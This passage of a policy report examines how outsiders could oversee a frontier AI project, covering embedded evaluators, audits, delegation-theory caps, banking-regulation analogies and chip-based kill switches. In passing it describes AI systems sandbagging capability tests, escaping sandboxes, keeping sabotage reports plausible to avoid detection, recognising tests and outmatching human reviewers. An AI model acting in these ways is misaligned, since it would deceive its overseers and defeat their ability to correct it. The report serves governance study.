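In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, and it can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. METR is so far the only evaluator at this level. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, and evaluators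 in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

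The assessors' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it covers agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,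 welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme does not meet the September pledge.

Even the better access is limited by the number of reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

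Evaluators of this kind do far more to help reviewers obtain the facts than to ensure that anyone acts on them. They can inspect and publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Publication might have more effect in a joint project, because member governments could act on a damning report, but they would still need an agreed way to do so.

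### Audits by outsiders

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, requires less than either scheme. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board reads the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

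According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the January date. As of early December 2026, most of the auditing was still to come. The company hires the auditor, and that arrangement has a poor record. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, that Andersen signed off on the books, and that neither firm survived.

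Two California bills from 2025 sought to give outside review more legal weight. SB 813, in its original text, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A certificate would help the developer defend itself against injury lawsuits, but a developer that failed certification could still release its model. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

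Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter of a new federal task force proposes examining whether laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would give the overseer this information without an audit or a halt to the laboratories' work.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they see | What they can stop |
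|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Supervisors paid from a common fund | Full decision records, with employee access | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people from a non-profit | Most internal systems, apart from a few categories | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four outside organisations | Agreed models, data and staff | Nothing reported |
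| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, then a board committee | The company's controls and audit reports | Only what the company's own board will stop |

### Reviewers with strong AI of their own

If the difficulty is the inspectors' lack of ability, the obvious fix is to give them AI as capable as the project's. They would use it to search the safety case for errors, repeat the tests and explain the hard parts. In the oversight games, the weaker overseer's chances fell as the gap in ability widened, so closing the gap should help. The inspectors would still see only what the project handed over and have no more power to stop things, but they could read everything they were given.

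*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a modest form of AI-assisted review for a different task, detecting loss of control over AI from publicly available information. AI sorts the signals, because human analysts would be too slow, and people interpret the results and decide. The aim is to multiply human analytical capacity without delegating judgement.

That division works as long as the inspectors can check their AI's sorting. Suppose the project hands over ten million log entries, and the inspectors carefully read the two hundred that their AI flags. They are then trusting the AI's judgement that the other 9,999,800 are harmless. They would catch crude mistakes by sampling some of the unflagged entries, but would probably miss a pattern that only a superhuman system could see.

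Inspectors of a joint project may also struggle to find an independent AI as strong as the project's. Under MacAskill's plan, members would promise not to train very large models without the organisation's approval, so the only AI that strong would probably be the project's own. The inspectors could run a separate copy on separate hardware, which would stop the project's managers from tampering with it. But the copy might share the original's faults, and if the original produced a misleading safety case, the copy might help to defend it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare one model checking another to the old legal rule that one witness is no witness.

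Inspectors could do part of the work of checking the reviewers' AI by planting known faults in old safety cases and counting how many it finds. They could do this without following its reasoning. But the test covers only faults that people can invent, and a capable model might recognise that it is being tested. A second AI could check the first, but then something would have to check the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that institutions have the same problem, writing that "There is no last checker, only the next one".

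The inspectors therefore still need some checks that people can carry out for themselves, such as confirming that a data centre has no power.

### What Ashby's law implies

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a general form of this problem. His law of requisite variety compares the number of different disturbances that can affect a system with the number of different responses available to its regulator.

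Suppose the project can present its inspectors with twelve situations that differ in ways that matter, and they have three responses: approve, refuse, or demand changes. Suppose also that any one response leads to a different outcome in each situation. With only three responses for twelve situations, the inspectors must use at least one response in four or more of them, so at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes remain possible. To bring about the one outcome they want every time, they would need twelve responses. If V stands for variety measured as a logarithm, the general rule is

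V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

This is a lower bound, and a regulator with enough responses can still choose the wrong ones. Nobody can count the situations that a real AI project might create, so the law gives no figure for how strong an inspectorate must be. It does show two ways to strengthen review. Better AI gives inspectors a wider range of responses, because they can tell more situations apart and tailor a demand to each. Limiting what the project may do reduces the range of situations they have to respond to.

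A third possibility is a halt, which breaks the law's assumption that different situations lead to different outcomes under the same response. A data centre without power computes nothing, whether the training run was dangerous or excellent. An inspectorate can therefore halt a project it could never steer. But a halt also stops good runs, and it keeps people safe only while they can do without the project. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

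### A stop fixed in advance

Stock exchanges have used automatic trading halts since 1988, following the crash of October 1987. Trading stops if prices fall to a level set in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is justified. The halt gives people time to find out what is happening.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a scheme that is mostly about review, but they model its third measure on the exchange halt, which is a structural limit because nobody judges each trade. A rule that no training run above a stated amount of compute may start without the supervisor's approval is also a structural limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the idea to legal instruments for AI agents. For example, a clause can require an AI system to make contact at set intervals and treat silence beyond a set tolerance as a breach. Because a responsible person makes these decisions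 beforehand, she can supervise more than if she had to make each one as it arose.

Rules still need judgement, because they "relocate" discretion, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. This is fairly easy for a stock exchange, since the exchange itself produces the prices and everyone can see them. Two of the three triggers on their list are harder. A model might deliberately fail the tests that measure its capability level, and when agents left their sandbox in 2026, nobody understood what had happened for weeks. Compute is more like a price, because it depends on chips and electricity that people can count.

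The designers must also decide how a halt ends. An exchange reopens after a set time, which suits a market because most falls in price are not disasters. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. If that body cannot follow the safety case, it may be unable to justify an extension, and the training run would resume. If the run instead stayed stopped until the body approved it, the project would have to explain the safety case, and the inspectors could wait until it did.

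## When a fixed limit does better than a reviewer's judgement

An automatic halt spares overseers from judging each case, but somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers it. A threshold set too low stops useful work, and one set too high lets dangerous work go ahead. Economists have studied a similar problem, which they call delegation, for decades. A manager knows less than her subordinate and cannot check his reasons, so she rules out some options in advance and lets him choose freely among the rest. The theory helps work out how tight such a limit should be.

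### The delegation model

The theory calls the person with authority the principal and the better-informed person the agent. In the basic model, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1984, the agent knows facts that determine the right decision but wants something slightly different from what the principal wants. She cannot correct this with money, by paying him more for modest choices and less for ambitious ones. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, note that this situation is common within firms, in regulation and in politics. The members of a joint project would face it too, because they own the project and any fine would come out of their own budgets.

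*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the principal's problem comes down to choosing a set of permitted decisions. She commits to the set, the agent picks the decision he likes best from it, and she accepts his choice. If his preferences are close enough to hers, the best set is an interval, meaning a range with no gaps. For an agent who always wants too much, the interval amounts to a cap.

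Suppose a joint project has to choose the size of its next training run. The best size for the members is t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale of compute. The project's managers know t, but the members do not. The managers want a run of size t + b, perhaps because they get most of the credit for a success and bear little of the risk. If the actual run has size x, the members lose (x − t)², so doubling the distance from t quadruples their loss. The calculations below use b = 0.25.

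The members could ask the managers for their preferred size and subtract 0.25. This stops working once the managers expect it, because they can ask for t + 0.5 and get the size they wanted. The members do better if they decide how they will respond before hearing the request. Melumad and Shibano find that when the two sides disagree enough, introducing communication helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party, so the managers might well resist such an arrangement.

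The members have three simple options:

- **Full freedom.** The managers always choose t + b, and the loss is always b² = 0.0625.
- **One fixed size.** The members ignore the managers and order a run of 0.5 every time. The average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833.
- **A cap.** The managers may choose any size up to 1 − b, which is 0.75.

The cap has two effects. When t is below 0.5, the managers choose t + 0.25, which is under the cap, and the loss is b² as before. When t is above 0.5, they would like to exceed the cap, so they choose 0.75 whatever t is. In those cases t lies between 0.5 and 1, which puts 0.75 exactly in the middle, and the average loss is only b²/3. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

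(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

which is 0.0417. The cap removes a third of the loss from full freedom, although the members never find out what t was.

If the cap were higher, the run would be too large on average in the cases where the managers hit it, and if it were lower, the run would be too small. In this example the cap of 0.75 never does worse than full freedom. Even when the right size is 1, the cap makes the run 0.25 too small, while full freedom would make it 0.25 too large.

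The cap removes a share 4b/3 of the loss, where b is the managers' bias, so it makes little difference when b is small. At b = 0.5 the best cap is 0.5 and the managers always hit it, which gives the same result as ordering one fixed size. The formula doesn't apply to larger biases, because the members then gain nothing from what the managers know.

### Adding a reviewer

The following example is this report's own and goes beyond the published papers. Suppose a reviewer examines every run before it starts. With probability p she discovers the right size and orders it. Otherwise she notices nothing and the managers' choice stands.

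Review without a cap leaves an average loss of (1 − p)b², so it removes a share p of the original loss. A cap on its own removes a share 4b/3, so review beats the cap when p is greater than 4b/3. At b = 0.25 the reviewer has to succeed more than one time in three. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a large gap, oversight succeeds less often than that in three of the four games. The threshold rises with the project's bias, reaching about 53% at b = 0.4.

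The members can also use both. The reviewer may order a smaller run than the cap allows, but she cannot approve a larger one. Let c be the cap. Raising it slightly helps the members when the right size is above c, and the total benefit is proportional to (1 − c)². It hurts them when the right size is below c and the managers use the extra room, unless the reviewer steps in, and that total cost is proportional to (1 − p)b². The two balance when

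c = 1 − b√(1 − p).

| Chance that the reviewer corrects a run | Loss with review alone | Best cap alongside review | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.1 | 0.0563 | 0.76 | 0.0380 |
| 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.82 | 0.0224 |
| 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.92 | 0.0049 |

The best cap is tighter when the reviewer is worse, but the members never gain by dismissing the reviewer. Even a reviewer who succeeds only one time in ten reduces the loss by about 9% compared with the cap alone. A cap is still worth having alongside a very good reviewer, though it can be loose.

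The members may not know how good their reviewer is. Suppose they believe she succeeds 90% of the time and set the cap at 0.92, but the project gets past her every time. The loss is 0.0473, whereas a cap of 0.75 would have reduced it to 0.0417. If they keep the cap at 0.75 and she does succeed 90% of the time, the loss is 0.0089 rather than 0.0049. Overrating the reviewer therefore adds slightly more to the loss than underrating her. It is also the more likely mistake for inspectors who have read forty safety cases without finding anything wrong.

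### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the cap binds, but a powerful project might evade it or get the members to change it. The model also assumes that a mistaken reviewer does no harm, since she either finds the right size or leaves the managers' choice alone, whereas a real reviewer can confidently choose the wrong size.

Suppose instead that the reviewer always orders the size she believes is right and is typically off by e, so the average loss is e². With no cap, her orders help only if e is smaller than the managers' bias of 0.25. A reviewer who knows nothing and always orders 0.5 is typically off by 0.29, so the members would be better off without her. A cap makes her review harder to justify, because it has already removed much of the loss she could have prevented. So limits might have to replace review after all if the reviewers were inaccurate enough and could impose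 their own answers.

A project that can mislead its reviewers might steer their errors in its favour. This is a reason to let reviewers set limits below the cap but never above it. The members would then lose some useful work to reviewers' mistakes, but those mistakes would not let the project exceed the cap.

Another assumption is that the members know how biased the managers are. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that this is unrealistic for AI systems, and treats both the system's alignment and its capability as uncertain. Uncertainty about bias changes the best cap. Suppose the members think the managers are equally likely to have no bias or to want 0.5 too much. The average bias is still 0.25, but the best cap falls from 0.75 to about 0.65, because an overshoot twice as large does more than twice the harm.

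A cap may still be the right kind of limit in that situation. Tanner, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that a plain cap is best whatever the principal believes about the agent's preferences, provided that the agent's dissatisfaction rises steeply enough as the decision moves away from his ideal. Otherwise the principal does better to let him choose between a cap and a set of options that allows more extreme actions but forbids intermediate ones. An agent who wants to go a little too far must then choose between restraint and a much more extreme action, and he may choose restraint.

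All these agents want too much of something that the members also want. *Friend or Foe* (2025) instead considers an AI that may want to hurt the person it advises. The designer does not know whether it does, and an AI that does will keep its reports plausible to avoid detection. Earlier work found that tests could solve the problem if the AI had imperfect recall and the designer could run enough of them, because a misaligned AI would either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid being caught. *Friend or Foe* studies how to restrict the AI's information and discretion so that the possible damage stays bounded.

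In the training-run example, a cap alone gives little protection against sabotage. The members would also need a floor, because a hostile AI could ruin the project by choosing a run that was far too small. Suppose an aligned AI would choose exactly the right size, while a hostile one would choose the permitted size furthest from it. If the members put the chance of hostility at 1%, the best permitted range centred on 0.5 runs from about 0.08 to 0.92. At 10% it shrinks to between 0.24 and 0.76. At 50% they should order a run of 0.5 whatever the AI recommends.

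Squared loss is also a mild measure of harm. It penalises a large overshoot heavily, but the members can always recover and carry on to the next run. If some sizes carried a risk of irreversible disaster, the members would want a cap well below where that risk began, even if it ruled out more good runs than the formula's cap would.

### Caps with an escape clause

The reviewer in the example works below the cap, but economists have also studied reviewers who work above it. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* models a principal who can pay to check the agent's information. If checking is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may do anything below the threshold without asking. If the threshold constrains him badly enough, he can request verification, and the principal then allows whatever the verified facts justify.

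*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) analyses a similar pattern in the World Trade Organization's tariff rules. Each government negotiates a cap and may set its tariffs anywhere below it without giving reasons. To exceed the cap, it has to show that circumstances justify doing so. Ordinary tariff decisions therefore don't need to be verified, and governments can still exceed their caps in an emergency.

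A joint project could work the same way, with free choice below some amount of compute and a full inspection for anything larger. But the escape clause depends on the inspectors being able to verify the project's reasons, and an outmatched inspectorate cannot reliably do this, however much it spends. If verification is expensive but possible, Halac and Yared find that the principal may do best to require it only for intermediate actions. That would be a strange rule for an AI project, because the largest training runs would go uninspected. Where verification is impossible, a cap without an escape clause is safer, and the members have to accept that it will sometimes block a run they would have wanted.

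### Rules and standards

Lawyers have a related debate about rules and standards. A rule, such as "No training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations", has its content fixed before anyone acts. "No reckless training runs" is a standard, because someone has to decide afterwards what counted as reckless. Structural limits are mostly rules, while reviewers of conduct mostly apply standards.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, because the drafters have to work out the details in advance, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. A rule therefore makes most sense for acts that are common and alike, since the drafting cost is paid once. A joint project might make only a few major decisions in its lifetime, each unlike the last, which would normally favour a standard.

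The capability gap makes the standard much harder for the adjudicator to apply, while counting operations still requires no judgement about the science. The project, meanwhile, might find the standard easy to interpret, because its AI could predict what the inspectors would accept and write the safety case accordingly.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. The managers would know before starting a run whether it would exceed 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but they would have to guess whether anyone would later call it reckless, and might guess in their own favour.

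Rules can still forbid harmless acts and permit harmful ones, as the borrowing cap does with loans, and drafters often respond by adding detail. Kaplow's analysis separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A rule can be so complicated that applying it takes as much expertise as applying a standard would.

### Simple and complex limits in banking

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) argues that bank regulators made their rules far too complex. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave it as a speech at a conference of central bankers. The title refers to how a dog, which knows no physics, can catch a frisbee by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant.

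The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital (mostly the owners' own money) a bank must have relative to its assets. The first, in 1988, was 30 pages long. It sorted assets into five classes of risk, and a bank could work out its requirement with pen and paper. Basel II, in 2004, had 347 pages and let banks use their own models to estimate risk. Basel III, in 2010, had 616 pages. The number of calculations a large bank had to make rose from single figures to several million. Under Basel II, regulators came to depend on the judgement of the banks they regulated, much as the joint project's inspectors would depend on the project's AI.

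Haldane and Madouros tested whether the extra detail helped, using about 100 banks worldwide with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. They compared two measures of each bank's strength before the crisis. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by assets adjusted for risk. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so a limit on it resembles a simple cap on borrowing.

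The failed banks' leverage ratios were significantly lower than those of the surviving banks, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly, so the simple measure had given a warning that the complex one had not.

The result reversed among 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this group, but the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex measures may work better for simpler banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. Alternatively, they suggest, the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American banks were already subject to a limit on it, which encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

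A model that combined five common indicators of a bank's health, fitted to 100 randomly chosen American banks, predicted failures among other banks less accurately than any one of those indicators alone. It also did worse than a model that gave every bank the same chance of failing. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it predicted better than the equal-chance model but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. Complex formulas need a lot of data, and the overseers of a joint project would have almost no earlier failures of similar projects to learn from.

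A simple limit still has to be set at the right level. Basel III proposed a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which lets a bank hold assets worth about 33 times its capital. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the world's largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the global financial crisis. They also estimate that a minimum of about 4% would have best balanced missing banks that failed against raising false alarms about banks that survived. They could calculate these figures only after the crisis.

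#### The reply

In a commentary also titled *The Dog and the Frisbee*, José De Gregorio (2012), a former governor of Chile's central bank, endorses the spirit of the speech but doubts its main evidence. He thinks the leverage ratio predicted failure mainly because regulators were not limiting it. Banks adjust whatever the regulator measures until it complies, and risk then shows up somewhere else. If regulators had limited leverage, he argues, the risk-weighted ratio might have been the better predictor. The American result is consistent with this, since leverage predicted failure poorly in the country that already limited it.

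De Gregorio's objection weakens the speech's evidence about prediction more than it weakens the case for caps. A borrowing cap can prevent some failures even if it makes the leverage ratio useless as a warning sign. But overseers should not use the same number as both a limit and a measure of danger. Developers under a compute cap would work harder to get better results from each operation, so compute would become a worse guide to their systems' capabilities. Inspectors would need to watch signs that the cap does not cover.

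He also explains why simple rules tend to become complicated. Legislators will be blamed if a crisis starts somewhere a short law did not cover, so they write a long one. Regulators worry about being accused of negligence, so they add detailed manuals, and the new staff who apply the manuals find new risks to regulate. Interest groups obtain exemptions, each of which needs a definition. The same pressures would affect a treaty between governments, whose negotiators would all have national companies to protect.

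Neither side wants limits to replace supervision. Haldane and Madouros ask for fewer, more experienced supervisors who use more judgement and a smaller rulebook, because they think monitoring many minor rules distracted supervisors from the risks that could destroy a bank. The same problem appeared later at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors raised 54 formal matters without mentioning the decisive risks. De Gregorio would build regulation around a few simple parameters, supported by more complex rules and by discretionary powers for risks that appear elsewhere. He is not optimistic about relying on simple rules alone, partly because large crises come only once or twice a century, so nobody gets much practice at choosing the right rules.

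He adds what he calls an iron law of regulation, that regulators should allow only activities they understand as well as the banks do. Chile forbids its banks many activities and restricts their use of derivatives. Applied literally to a joint project, this law would forbid most of the work the members founded the project to do. The members would have to decide how much of that work to allow without understanding it, and they could set that amount as a cap.

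## Spreading control of computing power

Limits on AI most often target compute. An inspector who cannot follow a safety case can still count the chips in a data centre and read its electricity meter, however capable the AI running there is. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Software is much harder to limit because people can copy it for almost nothing, send it across borders and change it instantly.

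Very few companies can supply the chips. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found several steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of those used for AI. Aguirre argues that a government could therefore check compliance with a limit through a handful of companies, without watching ordinary computer users.

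Data centres are concentrated too. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a limit, they could apply it to about 90% of this computing power without anyone else's consent. The figures count clusters by location, not ownership, and omit any that governments have hidden. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found data centres suitable for advanced AI development in only 32 countries, which leaves many countries with nothing to limit.

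This concentration is much less useful when one of the two governments is the one that needs restraining, because the chips are on its soil. The members of a joint project could try to solve this by agreeing, before the project starts, where its chips will be located.

### Data centres in several countries

Under MacAskill's plan for Intelsat for AGI, half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The aim is to guard against an American takeover, for example if Washington seized full control once AGI existed. Forethought says the American share is this large partly because the United States is more likely to join if it hosts half, and partly because electricity is cheaper there. The draft treaty includes the fifty-fifty split but doesn't mention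 the switches, so the founders would still have to agree on what the switches do and who may use them.

Suppose the United States did seize the project:

1. American officials take over the data centres on American soil and send the foreign staff home.
2. The other founders keep the data centres on their own territory, or turn them off.
3. They also try to turn off the American data centres.
4. If that works, the United States has none of the project's compute. If it fails, the United States has half.

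One way to measure the loss of half is to ask how long growth would take to replace it. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a project that drops to 1/k of its former size is back where it was

12 × log k / log g

months earlier. At fivefold growth a year, losing half (k = 2) costs about five months. If compute only doubles each year, it costs a full year.

Five months is a serious delay if a rival is three months behind, but the plan is designed so that no rival is that close. The loss could also be smaller than it looks, because a project with paying customers would use much of its compute to run AI for them. If it spent half on customers and half on research, a host that seized the American data centres could cut off the customers and do as much research as before.

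The host might also have other chips. Suppose the project owned 20 of every 100 units of compute in the world's largest clusters, ten in the United States and ten abroad, and that 75 of the 100 units were in the United States. A government willing to seize the project's data centres might also take over the private ones. It would then hold 75 of the 85 units it could have drawn on before, which would set it back by less than a month at fivefold annual growth. Dividing the project's compute therefore restrains the host only if the project owns most of the compute in the host country. MacAskill's plan would tend to give the project such a share, because it involves very large training runs and restricts frontier training outside the project.

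The other founders could do more damage by withholding new chips, since the chip industry depends on four of them. If the United States received no new chips while everyone else's compute kept growing fivefold a year, an equal split would become a five to one disadvantage after one year. But the others might struggle to keep growing without Nvidia's designs, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would not be a founder. An embargo also wouldn't stop the chips already installed from running. If AI research sped up so much that the important advances took months, the embargo would probably come too late. MacAskill's plan also divides the model weights among the founders, so it doesn't rely on the location of chips alone.

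Turning off the American half of the computing power is harder than keeping the other half. A remote switch fails if the host blocks the stop command, and a switch inside the building fails once the host controls the building. The switches would work best in the first hours of a takeover, before the host had secured everything. The other governments would therefore have to act on incomplete reports, knowing that a mistake would halt the project and insult its most powerful member.

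That is a hard decision, but superhuman AI does not make it much harder. A foreign minister can tell whether soldiers have entered a data centre or whether the host has expelled the foreign engineers. A quiet takeover is harder to detect. If the project's American managers gradually gave their own government better models and earlier results, the other founders would need a review of conduct to discover it, because nobody would have crossed a line that they could see from outside.

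A founder could also use its switch as a bargaining tool. During a trade dispute, it could threaten to stop the project, and the others could not be sure that it was bluffing. MacAskill suspects that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy its own share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. This would deter casual threats, because a founder that carried one out would permanently lose its own property. But the host would keep its own share running, so the others could cause at most the same limited loss as before.

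### Chips that stop without permission

A host can block a command to stop, but blocking a message gains it nothing if the chips need that message to keep running. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposes a scheme of this kind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would rather rely on legal liability for AI harms, and offers the scheme for a world in which liability turns out to be too weak. It would work like this:

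1. Manufacturers put a small security component in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish their digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. At least one of the three bodies has no military ties.
3. The component checks that all three signatures are there and lets the hardware run for another week.
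4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, the hardware stops.

The signatures would not name particular machines, so the bodies could not authorise one data centre without authorising all of them. Buterin sees this as an advantage because it leaves no practical way to exempt militaries. He thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that governments would exempt their own from any ordinary safety law.

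The aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 90% cut takes it back about 17 months, and a 99% cut about 34 months. Buterin accepts less than 100% because a full cut would mean putting kill switches in people's laptops or coercing small countries. He also thinks having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumers.

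Buterin calls both the scheme and liability stopgaps. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, so the pause helps only if people use it to build defences, such as those against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. He expects a year of concentrated effort in an emergency to achieve far more than a normal year, but gives no evidence for how much more.

#### Who decides whether to sign

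The scheme still requires judgement, because three bodies must each decide every week whether AI has become dangerous enough to stop. In most weeks they would sign without much thought. After two hundred uneventful weeks, signing might become a habit, as approval did for the inspectors who had read forty safety cases.

Refusing would also stop almost all industrial AI in the world, even if the body were worried about only one training run, because the feature that prevents exemptions for militaries also prevents them for hospitals, banks and power companies. A body that could not follow the safety case and was only fairly worried would probably sign. The scheme suits an emergency that everyone can see, such as an AI system visibly out of control, much better than a dispute about an argument that few people understand.

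Requiring three signatures helps if the bodies reach their decisions separately. If all three took their technical advice from the joint project, or from the project's own AI, they would probably make the same mistake at the same time. At least one of them would need its own sources and staff.

Aguirre describes a more selective version, in which a user receives a licence for a limited amount of computation and needs a new one when it runs out. Whoever issues the licences can turn off a single model by refusing to renew its licence. By default, he notes, this would be the company that sells the chips, but the system could instead require signatures from several parties. Selective licences would let the members of a joint project stop one training run without interrupting hospitals' computing. But somebody would have to decide who deserves a licence, and governments could ask for the exemptions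 that Buterin wants to rule out.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) separate the ability to stop AI development from the decision to do so. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks AI development on its present course is likely to lead to human extinction. Their "Off Switch" consists of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world stop dangerous AI development on demand. A "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers had good reason to think development could resume safely, possibly decades later. They want a Halt, but argue that people who don't should still support an Off Switch, since governments could also use it against terrorism and other security threats.

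They judge that this path has a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control, and a medium risk of locking in something bad, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They also consider it hard to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI, and incomplete as a strategy. The paper leaves much of the design as open research questions, including which compute governments would need to monitor after a Halt began. In a related proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs. Verification is central to their proposal because the two countries do not trust each other.

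Whoever decides when a Halt should end would face the same difficulty as the inspectors of the joint project, but would have much more time. The most capable AI stops improving during a Halt, so the capability gap no longer widens while that person works.

### Are the chips ready?

Buterin's scheme depends on hardware that checks signatures reliably, even against its owner's wishes. Aguirre is optimistic about such hardware and believes that AI chips already have what a first version of a compute limit would need. Many phones contain a component that accepts only approved software and lets the owner disable the phone after a theft. Apple can lock a lost device remotely, and Intel and IBM sell processors whose extra capacity they unlock later.

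Besides granting permission, the same technology could show roughly where a chip is. A chip that answers a signed message within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because light covers 300 kilometres in one millisecond and the signal has to travel there and back. Timing the replies to several stations could narrow down the location. The technology could also stop a chip from connecting to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of the clusters people can build.

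More ambitious designs were still a long way off in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Engineers would seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could then prove that the chip had stayed within agreed limits without revealing what its owner was computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out ways of building the parts, including hardware that could be added to existing chips. The companion report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that flexHEGs are technically hard to implement and could govern only frontier AI, and that technical verification has limits.

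These assessments are compatible because checking a signature is much simpler than watching and proving everything a chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on two simpler measures at the same time. With offline licensing, a chip needs a new licence after a certain amount of use. With fixed sets, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of chips.

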